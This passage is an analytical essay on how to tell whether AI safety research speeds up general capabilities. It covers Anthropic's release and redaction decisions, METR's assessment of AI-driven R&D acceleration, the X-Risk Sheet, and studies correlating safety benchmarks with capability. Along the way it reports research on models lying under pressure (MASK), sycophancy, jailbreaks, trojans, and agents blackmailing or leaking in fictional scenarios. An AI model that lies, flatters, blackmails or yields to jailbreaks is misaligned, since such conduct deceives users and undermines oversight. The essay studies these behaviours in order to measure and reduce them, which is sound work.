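Anthropic also tried to be careful about demonstrating advanced capabilities, even without publishing how it had achieved them. It trained the first version of Claude, its main language model, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. By March 2023 it had started to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

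This decision depended on what other companies had already released, so it followed a different principle from the publication rule. It also covered acceleration through sales and publicity, which the publication rule does not cover.

Following the two principles, Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022 but published Bai and colleagues' detailed account of training an assistant with RLHF. The reader who wanted to restrict some alignment capabilities research pointed to this tension. If much of Claude's usefulness came from RLHF and AI feedback, then worrying about releasing Claude largely meant worrying about the effects of alignment capabilities research.

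Others in the discussion gave Anthropic credit for its restraint, since it could have released Claude before ChatGPT and gained attention and investment. But one of them pointed out that learning something is possible can give a competitor most of what it needs to reproduce it. Holding back a model is therefore most effective while few people know what it can do. Holding back Claude could not have delayed the wider race for long, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

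### METR's assessment and its redactions

*Core views on AI safety* was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026. Later that year, the company gave the same reason for secrecy about an outside assessment of its research.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the question between August and October 2026. The team examined employee surveys and internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 people.

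METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and the causes add up, AI help would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2.

Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may differ for tasks without them.

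Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement allowed METR to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This gives outsiders a rough idea of what is missing, which they did not have with MIRI's private research.

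Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks is one of the redacted parts of METR's assessment. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. This is among its most worrying conclusions, and the public has to take it largely on trust. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all.

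METR's assessment was meant to measure a risk, so a rule based on aim would have allowed publishing it in full. Anthropic instead considered what competitors could do with the information in it. That is a better way to look for capability externalities, because a competitor can use a fact about training regardless of why it was written down. It also gives Anthropic much more discretion than a rule based on aim would.

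The redactions soon led to a dispute with Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. Byrne asked for the unredacted assessment, but White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White wrote that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and likely to help other developers, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

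The redactions are little evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company would want to remove much the same information whether it was trying to prevent a dangerous race or win one. Byrne's proposal at least separates the two worries. A parliamentary committee does not train AI models, and letting it read the assessment in confidence would help competitors only if somebody leaked it. Conjecture's "private" level, which allows disclosure to particular groups, is meant for cases like this.

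Outside checks matter because a company may misjudge its own acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's August account of the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

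METR's estimate also illustrates why secrecy achieves less at a company than at MIRI, since Anthropic's own models have been improving faster. Much of that acceleration apparently came from AI assistants, which supports the objection that assistants that help alignment research also help capabilities research. The estimate does not show how much of their usefulness comes from RLHF.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recently announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Amodei argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He said that no particular incident had prompted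 the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the quality of its alignment.

In 2022 Anthropic trained its model and then held back the release, whereas this time it postponed the training itself. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to projects that include alignment. Some of them may well invent reinforcement learning algorithms for safety purposes, and Anthropic will have to decide whether to publish those algorithms.

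## Measuring whether a method improves safety more than capabilities

Unlike Anthropic's categories, which depend on researchers' goals, the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in June 2022 depends on what a method does to a model. A method's effects often differ from its purpose. Researchers developed pretraining mainly to make models more capable, but it also made them more robust. Much ordinary capabilities research would count as safety research if a better safety score were enough.

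Researchers first measure how much their method improves a safety metric. They also measure how much it changes something that usually correlates with general capabilities, such as the reward an agent earns in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. They then ask whether safety improved by more than it would have by default.

### Subtracting the trend

On many safety metrics, more capable models do better even if nobody has tried to make them safer. If you plot safety against capability for ordinary models, they lie roughly along a rising line. A method that only moves a model up this line has made it safer just as any capability improvement would. To improve safety by more than that, a method must lift the model above the line.

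Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio" and give no formula. A literal ratio would fail in the case they like best, where a method leaves capabilities unchanged, because it would mean dividing by zero. A difference expresses the idea better:

$$D = \Delta S - \beta\,\Delta C$$

Here ΔS is the gain on the safety metric and ΔC is the gain on the capability measure. The slope of the trend, β, is the number of safety points that usually come with one extra capability point. D is the safety gain that the trend does not explain.

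Suppose a laboratory has an image classifier that scores 76 on both measures, and that β is 0.5. It tries four methods, with these invented results:

| Method | ΔC | ΔS | Safety change the trend predicts | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model | +8 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Adding a detector to the same model | 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Adding new training data | +4 | +5 | +2 | +3 |
| Removing half the training data | −6 | 0 | −3 | +3 |

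The larger model is safer, but only by as much as the trend predicts, so the test flags it. The detector passes easily. The new training data passes the differential progress standard because D is positive, but fails the stricter standard for cautious researchers, which allows almost no gain in capabilities.

Removing half the data also gives a positive D, because the model becomes less capable while its safety stays the same. The test should therefore also require ΔS to be positive.

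The looser standard is a worse check on capability gains when the trend is flat. If β is 0, a method that adds 3 points of safety and 20 points of capability has a D of 3 and passes. D shows whether the safety gain is more than a by-product of greater capability, but not whether the capability gain is small, so anyone worried about the externality has to look at ΔC separately.

### Anomaly detection

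Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the test with anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those in a model's training data. For example, an image classifier might receive a photo of a species it was not trained on. If it detects the anomaly, it can flag the photo for a person to check instead of guessing.

The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector scores each input by how unusual it looks and flags those that score above a threshold. The curve shows, for every threshold, what share of anomalies the detector catches and what share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input.

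For example, a detector might give two anomalies scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two ordinary images scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an anomaly with an ordinary image, and the anomaly has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 75 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and a perfect detector gets 100.

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted ImageNet accuracy against AUROC for anomaly detection across a range of models. More accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies. One method on the chart improved detection only as much as the trend predicted from the model's gain in accuracy, while another made detection better than the trend predicted for a model of that accuracy.

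Hendrycks also discussed the chart in "Pragmatic AI Safety", a 2022 series of posts with Thomas Woodside. They wrote that perfect accuracy "does not come close to solving anomaly detection". Extending the trend to 100 per cent accuracy gives an AUROC of only about 88 per cent. On this estimate, a classifier that made no mistakes on ImageNet would still rank an anomaly below an ordinary image about 12 times in 100.

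The estimate extrapolates the trend well beyond the models used to fit it, and models trained in new ways might not follow it. But the trend can help safety researchers choose problems before anyone has invented a method. If ordinary progress would leave much of a safety problem unsolved, they have more reason to work on it.

### Six questions to ask before the experiments

Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, has 15 questions on how a piece of research affects existential risk. Questions 9 to 14 deal with the balance between safety and capabilities, and researchers can at least attempt them before they have results. The first two of these need written answers, and the other four are boxes to tick for yes.

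| Question | What it asks | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Authors have to make their case and consider objections |
| 10. Red teaming | How might it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks? | Authors have to look for drawbacks in their own work |
| 11. General tasks | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | A yes is some evidence of an externality, but not decisive |
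| 12. General goals | Does it improve, or help research towards, goals such as prediction, efficiency, following clear instructions, helpfulness, reasoning or planning? | As for question 11 |
| 13. General aptitude | In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill? | A skill that goes with intelligence in people may do so in AI |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Does it advance safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities? | A yes suggests a relatively large externality |

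Question 13, the most unusual, in effect estimates the slope of the trend using people instead of models. Hendrycks and Woodside apply this reasoning to predicting world events, noting that forecasting skill and IQ are not strongly related. But abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. A pocket calculator is quick at long multiplication but can't do well on other tests, whereas people who are quick at it probably do.

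The form has no scoring system. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive, and they do not say how many ticks should stop a project. Question 12 is also very broad, since its full list has about 20 goals and ends with "or similar capabilities". The answer depends heavily on how large an effect must be to count.

### How Hendrycks and Mazeika answered them

They filled in the form for five published papers. For adversarial training, they answered question 9 by citing the loss of accuracy and the extra training costs. This is a strong answer, but it relies on experimental results. Beforehand, a researcher could reasonably have guessed that training on difficult images would improve accuracy generally.

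Under question 10, Hendrycks and Mazeika mentioned later research in which adversarial training improved language models. They still left boxes 11 and 12 blank because, they said, this was a "one-off improvement" with little room for further gains and was not part of the original paper. But question 12 is whether the work helps research towards general goals, and other people's use of a method seems to count as such help. Their reading therefore leaves out most of the capability gains that come from others reusing a method.

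The Jiminy Cricket games mostly overlapped with Jericho, an existing set of text games, so they gave capabilities researchers few new games to train agents on. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged in their answer to question 10 that the faster text generation "contributes to general capabilities research". They still left question 12 blank because they considered the change minor, although that question's list includes both efficiency and generation.

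They were probably right that the effect was small. But they were two of the paper's authors, and part of their reasoning was that other people had already done the same thing. That concerns replaceability, meaning how soon others would have done the work anyway, which the two measurements don't cover.

Another of their own papers introduced Outlier Exposure, which trains an anomaly detector on a wide variety of unusual examples so that it learns to recognise kinds of anomaly it has never seen. Under question 10, they wrote that better anomaly detection might improve active learning, in which a model selects the examples it would learn most from. They again left question 12 blank, because the two fields had had little crossover.

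In each of these cases, the answer to question 10 described a plausible route to greater capabilities, but the authors found a reason not to tick question 12. Each reason is sensible on its own, but an author who accepts all of them can excuse almost any modest side effect.

The remaining two papers show how much the answers depend on the imagination of whoever fills in the form. One presents Neural Cleanse, a method for finding "trojans", hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that reliable trojan detection might lead armed forces to trust AI more and so encourage AI weapons. They thought the benefits outweighed this risk, which no capability benchmark would have revealed.

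The other paper proves that, under weak assumptions, the best strategies in many decision problems involve gaining power. For question 10 they wrote only "N/A". MIRI would have been more cautious about a new theoretical result.

### Predictions for twelve areas of research

In "Pragmatic AI Safety", Hendrycks and Woodside made similar judgements about whole areas of research. They asked how far general progress in AI would help with each safety problem (roughly the slope β), and how far progress on that problem would advance general capabilities.

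| Area | Help from general progress | Effect on general capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Making models averse to power | Probably harmful | Lowers them, by restricting what a model can do |
| Honesty | Little evidence of any | Small if researchers avoid working on accuracy |
| Moral decision-making | Some | Small if researchers model moral values and not preferences about tasks |
| Automated moral philosophy | Some | Can be small, but very large for general research tools |
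| Resistance to adversarial inputs | Barely any | Negative for images; positive for some work on text |
| Anomaly detection | Some | Small, because most methods leave the model unchanged |
| Calibration (matching confidence to accuracy) | Often some | None by default, for the same reason |
| Finding trojans | None known | Unlikely |
| Transparency | Models have become harder to understand | None so far, as of 2022 |
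| Cyberdefence | Some | Small, because much of the work is engineering |
| Forecasting for political leaders | Possibly some | Uncertain; discourage the work if it advances general capabilities |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Mixed | Small if researchers avoid simply making agents better at games |

The predictions for anomaly detection and calibration have the firmest basis, because a method that reads a finished model's outputs and adjusts its confidence does not change the model. A researcher can tell from a one-page proposal whether a method works this way, while few other parts of the analysis are easy to apply in advance.

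Even then, others may use the tool to advance capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of a lie detector for AI, which could uncover knowledge hidden in a model and might then help bring out more advanced abilities. They suggest that researchers study how the model represents truth instead of querying what it knows.

Many of the other predictions depend on how researchers do the work, so a verdict on a whole area is weak evidence about any particular project in it.

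Research on adversarial text shows that two projects with the same aim can affect general capabilities differently. Automatically generated attacks on language models did not markedly improve general capabilities, but examples people wrote to fool the models seemed to. If general progress barely improves resistance to such attacks, as Hendrycks and Woodside believe, the slope is close to zero. Training on the human-written examples could then pass the looser standard because it improved resistance, even though it also seemed to improve general capabilities.

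Some evidence suggests that intuition is a poor guide here. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, found it difficult to predict which ones are uncorrelated with general capabilities. This is a problem for the sheet, because a researcher can only rely on prediction before running the experiments.

### The choice of measure

A weakness of measurement is that researchers choose what to measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples of capability measures but no rule for selecting them. Suppose a training method raises a chatbot's honesty score by 6 points and its instruction-following score by 10 points, but has no effect on its score in school examinations. If β is 0.5 for both capability measures, D is 6 when researchers use the examination score and 1 when they use the instruction-following score. Under the stricter standard, the method would be flagged only if they used the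 instruction-following score.

A researcher could report only the examination results without lying. It would be safer to measure several abilities and give the most weight to the largest gain, especially on tasks that customers or other researchers care about.

The safety metric can also be misleading. Hendrycks and Woodside warn against using the Brier score as the main measure of calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in each answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

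A model that is right 70 per cent of the time but assigns 80 per cent confidence to every answer has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22. A second model that is right 85 per cent of the time and assigns 95 per cent confidence to every answer scores about 0.14. Both models are overconfident by 10 percentage points, so the second is no better calibrated and has a better score only because it is right more often.

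Subtracting the trend should remove much of this false progress if someone has measured the trend. A new safety problem may have no earlier results from which to estimate it, and then the looser standard can't be applied. Even when the trend has been estimated, the estimate may be uncertain. In the laboratory example, the new training data had a D of 3 with a slope of 0.5, but would have had a D of −1 with a slope of 1.5.

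### Safety as a selling point

Hendrycks and Woodside knew that the two measurements miss the commercial effects of safety research. They wrote that companies are more likely to deploy systems that people consider safe, so safety research could bring about the dangers sooner even if it did not improve capabilities. But they considered this "a very small effect" compared with that of working directly on capabilities.

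They added that worrying too much about it "proves too much", because any discussion of existential risk might draw attention to AI and attract investment, and they did not think this was a good reason to keep quiet. This is a fair reply to anyone who would abandon safety research over any acceleration of AI capabilities, however slight.

It doesn't show that the effect is always small, and they gave no estimate of its size. Comparing it with capabilities research is also a weak test. A safety researcher needs to know whether the acceleration is small compared with the safety benefit, which will vary from project to project. For example, a better trojan detector probably attracts few chatbot subscribers, while a method that makes a chatbot pleasant and dependable may attract many.

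The X-Risk Sheet partly makes up for this, because question 12 includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, both of which matter to customers. Hendrycks and Mazeika also considered the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort (Google Brain, for example, had no safety research team), but that the field should be on guard in future. By that reasoning, the objection grows more serious as companies build up their safety teams.

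### Whether safety work needs more capable models

Some researchers argue that the test is too strict because they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. For example, a model that cannot reason well may not be much use for studying how to supervise reasoning.

Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that safety researchers already had plenty of important and neglected problems to work on with existing models. Capabilities research was not neglected, so they could leave it to others and use the improved models when they arrived.

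Hendrycks and Woodside were slightly more flexible. They accepted that a capability advance might be worth making if safety research could no longer progress without one, but they objected to working on general capabilities for years to begin studying a particular safety problem.

The advice to wait is persuasive for university researchers, who would contribute little to capabilities and can use other people's models. It is less persuasive when the necessary models are private, or when safety research takes so long that starting after others do would leave too little time. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it says that Constitutional AI and debate work only on large models. But this argument supports having access to such models more clearly than being the first to build them.

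Another objection is that a well-intentioned organisation should advance capabilities as fast as possible to build powerful AI before less careful rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They added that even if someone could, putting more resources into safety might reduce the risk more.

### Use of the sheets

The X-Risk Sheet soon met with scepticism. Scholl's essay *Safetywashing* (2022), which shares its title with the later benchmark study, used the word to mean presenting projects as friendlier to alignment than they are. In the comments, Hendrycks recommended the sheets as a remedy and said that his group now included them in its papers. He linked to one such paper, on using AI to forecast world events, which the group had posted the day before.

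The sheets reminded a commenter called Bird Concept of safety questionnaires in undergraduate psychology classes, where most students did what they wanted and then adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The forecasting paper's sheet argued that better forecasts could help political leaders make decisions in an increasingly complex world. Bird Concept had worked on AI forecasting for about two years and concluded that it did not matter much for alignment. The commenter thought that a similar justification could be written for most AI papers, so the sheets might increase safetywashing if they became common.

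Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought vague blog posts and private conversations were easier to exploit. Without the sheet, the forecasting paper would still have been presented to funders as relevant to safety, and Bird Concept would have had nothing in writing to criticise. Likewise, readers can dispute Jiminy Cricket's blank box because the paper gives a reason for it. This helps only if somebody reads the sheets critically. Woodside hoped that reviewers and funders would, and suggested requiring sheets only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek AI safety funding.

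Later that year, a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, offered money for similar analyses. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) announced $50,000 in awards for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, and another $50,000 for the best papers. Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about the risks or how to reduce them. The announcement did not require an X-Risk Sheet or any measurement of capabilities, so a paper could apparently win by explaining its safety benefits well.

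A later competition came closer to this test. The Center for AI Safety's *USD250k in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* (2024) offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for new safety benchmarks. To avoid encouraging general advances in capabilities, entries had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities". Judges assessed the entries, whereas authors have the final say on their own work with the sheets. The rule applied to benchmarks, before individual methods are tested on them. If a benchmark separates safety from capabilities well, researchers will find it harder to improve their scores just by building a more capable model.

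## Checking whether a safety benchmark measures general capability

SafeBench's judges had to decide for themselves whether a benchmark separated safety from capabilities. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren, Hendrycks and others, offers a way to calculate this. The researchers checked whether the more capable of many finished models also got better safety scores. If they do, a developer can raise the safety score just by building a more capable model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

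### Computing the capabilities correlation

The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the models' scores on several capability benchmarks in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
2. Find the table's first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as widely as possible, given that the squared weights add up to 1. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score.
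3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark, where higher means safer. This is the capabilities correlation.

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five invented models, with two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse.

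| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 10 | −1.0 | 45 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 41 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 72 | 62 |

When there are only two capability benchmarks and they rise together, both get the same weight, about 0.71. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average on both, so its capability score is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41, or 2.0. The component explains 85 per cent of the variance in the two columns. The rest comes from models that are better at one subject than the other.

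The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C trade places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance they add up to 26, and the correlation is −0.3. A developer could therefore expect a more capable model to score better on truthfulness, but not on jailbreak resistance.

### Results for models up to 2024

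The researchers used twelve capability benchmarks and analysed 27 base models, which had only been pretrained, separately from 26 chat models. The first principal component explained 78.3 per cent of the variance for base models and 70.8 per cent for chat models. Among base models, the capability score had a 96.5 per cent correlation with the computing power used in training, so the score did not just reflect the choice of benchmarks.

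*Safetywashing* gives correlations as percentages, so 78.7 per cent means 0.787. For comparison, the chat models' capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The researchers called anything below 40 per cent low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score reflects | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
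| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning people's votes against another anonymous model | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
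| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are consistent with the argument that people prefer smarter models, which is also relevant to RLHF.

A negative correlation means that more capable models got worse safety scores. This is nearly true by design for WMDP, because a model gets a better safety score by answering more questions wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. A developer can't present a larger model as progress on WMDP, but could get an excellent score by damaging a model's general capabilities.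 So a strong negative correlation is also a reason to check whether a better safety score came from a loss of general capability.

GPQA and QuALITY are in the table because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully judge. *Safetywashing* concludes that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways to improve general capabilities. The correlations are weak evidence for this because they are based on how well models answer the questions by themselves, whereas an oversight experiment may measure how often a person who doesn't know the answer gets it right with a model's help. *Safetywashing* makes a stronger case that existing evaluations do not separate better supervision from better answers.

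### How well verbal arguments predicted the results

For most areas, the researchers give arguments for and against working on the problem before giving the correlations. For adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model), one argument is that robustness is like resistance to poison, which doesn't make a person noticeably more intelligent. An opposing argument is that a robust model must have learned better representations, which would help it with everything.

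Each argument fits some of the benchmarks. ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, had a capabilities correlation of 81.5 per cent. ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos that are hard to classify, had a correlation of 97.9 per cent with ordinary image accuracy. But the correlation was −41.8 per cent for images that an algorithm had altered to cause mistakes, and it was also negative for the jailbreak benchmarks. Neither argument distinguishes between these cases. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside expected general progress to barely help with adversarial inputs, which was right for jailbreaks but wrong for ANLI.

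The researchers concluded that intuitive arguments predict the correlations poorly. But this was not a forecasting test, because nobody recorded predictions in advance and Hendrycks wrote the arguments for both sides. Some intuitive judgements were also correct. For example, the researchers considered it obvious that WMDP would have a negative correlation, and it did. They noticed that the benchmark of moral knowledge tracked capability while those of moral behaviour did not, but they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring.

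Even so, the results are a problem for tests that rely on judgement. Several questions on the X-Risk Sheet require researchers to judge whether a safety goal is separate from general capabilities. If two benchmarks in the same area can give opposite results, an answer about "robustness" or "truthfulness" as a whole is not much better than a guess. Judgements about how a particular method works can be more reliable, for example when the method is a detector that only reads a finished model's outputs.

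### Why a correlated benchmark does not condemn a method

Even if more capable models score higher on a safety benchmark, a method that raises the score does not necessarily make models more capable.

The Brier score, for example, combines accuracy and calibration. Across chat models, it had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time but always reports 95 per cent confidence. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. If the developer adjusts the reported confidence to 70 per cent, the score improves to 0.21. The answers don't change, so the model is better calibrated but no more capable. *Safetywashing* accepts that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

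A method can also advance capabilities while doing well on a safety benchmark that has a low or negative correlation with general capability. Sycophancy got worse in more capable models, so a sycophancy benchmark looks ideal. But the imaginary reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier would do well on it because it reduced flattery, and would still have a large externality because it halved the training needed.

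The capabilities correlation is therefore more useful for choosing a problem than for judging a technique. It indicates whether ordinary progress is likely to solve the problem. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post about the study, is mainly concerned with that question. It advises safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow and to leave the others to capabilities researchers. Finding out what a technique does to capabilities still requires measuring the same model with and without it.

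The researchers doubted that a norm of holding the model fixed would last. Early work on classifying corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general capability, but later work drifted away from them. When a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. This is a good reason to design benchmarks that have low correlations with general capability, but it isn't evidence about any particular method.

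### Criticisms and replies

In the discussion of the LessWrong post, the commenter nostalgebraist questioned the use of correlation. A diagram in the paper also mentioned the slope (how much the safety score rises with capability), but the methods section never explained it. If the truthfulness scores in the invented example ran only from 50.1 to 50.5, in the same order, the correlation would still be 0.9, but no company would advertise a gain of 0.4 points. nostalgebraist suggested reporting how much scores vary across models, or using the slope alone. adamk agreed that variance was a more natural way to make the point, and said the team had mainly wanted one standard measure for every benchmark.

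Another commenter, shash42, raised a more serious problem. Newer models are more capable, but they have probably also had more safety training, and that training alone could produce a correlation. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, even WMDP's correlation could become positive. Anyone who wanted a low correlation could also get one by choosing models with the right safety training.

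adamk accepted that the correlations were not causal and depended on the choice of models. In adamk's view they were a practical starting point, and worked best when all the models had been through similar training. The base models give a partial answer to shash42, since they had no chat training. Their correlations were still high for TruthfulQA (69.7 per cent), ETHICS (70.3 per cent) and QuALITY (90.5 per cent), so later safety training cannot explain those results. For human-written jailbreaks, however, the correlation was −79.2 per cent in base models and −31.4 per cent in chat models, which supports the view that training can change the relationship.

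shash42 also wondered why the researchers had not simply averaged the capability scores. adamk thought principal components gave a more principled set of weights, but suspected that an average would lead to much the same conclusions.

The small number of models is a further weakness. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 62 per cent among 26 unrelated models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. Eight of these models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the models were not all unrelated.

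### Newer models and benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the first principal component still explained 79.4 per cent of the variance across twelve capability benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard. Human preference also still correlates with capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 across 69 models between a capability scale and rankings on LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena.

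Zhu also gives some support to shash42's objection. The leading factor was closely associated with release date, so it may partly reflect other things that changed in newer models. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no drop at all.

The largest extension to safety benchmarks is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category. The correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. These findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

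One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question mentions that a man and a woman both go to the gym, and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. *Safetywashing* had warned about part of this test in 2024. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in commercial model releases.

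They also found that a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to group together. Some of the low correlations in the 2024 study may therefore come from comparing tests that were scored in different ways, though MT-Bench used a language model as the judge and still had a high correlation.

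Some of the same researchers tried to build a benchmark that separates safety from capability better. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a reason to say something false, then asked it neutral questions to establish what it believed. A statement that contradicted the model's belief counted as a lie, whether or not the belief was correct. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3 per cent for accuracy and −59.9 per cent for honesty. The benchmark does separate honesty from knowledge, but a model with no consistent belief cannot be counted as lying, so ignorance may account for some of the weaker models' honesty.

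Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are less settled. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation with capability was −0.44 among 21 models but −0.16 after they expanded the group to 40. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability rose from 0.08 to 0.34 in a similar expansion. Neither change was statistically clear.

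Wang and colleagues also show that results from a small group of models can be misleading. Two safety benchmarks appeared to conflict among their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. The choice of metric also mattered. On R-Judge, where a model decides whether records of agents' behaviour are safe, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe records that the model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.

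Desai and colleagues released all their scores, so a researcher can check a new benchmark by running it on some of the same models and comparing the rankings, without having to test dozens of models on everything.

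## Asking whether the work would have been done anyway

Tests of replaceability compare the world in which the research happens with a guess about the world in which it doesn't. The guess is necessary because nobody can rerun history to find out how a method changed the pace of AI development, whereas a laboratory can find out what the method does to a model by training the model with and without it. If a rival would have published the same method a month later, the laboratory brought it forward by only a month, however much the method raises benchmark scores.

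### The six-month view

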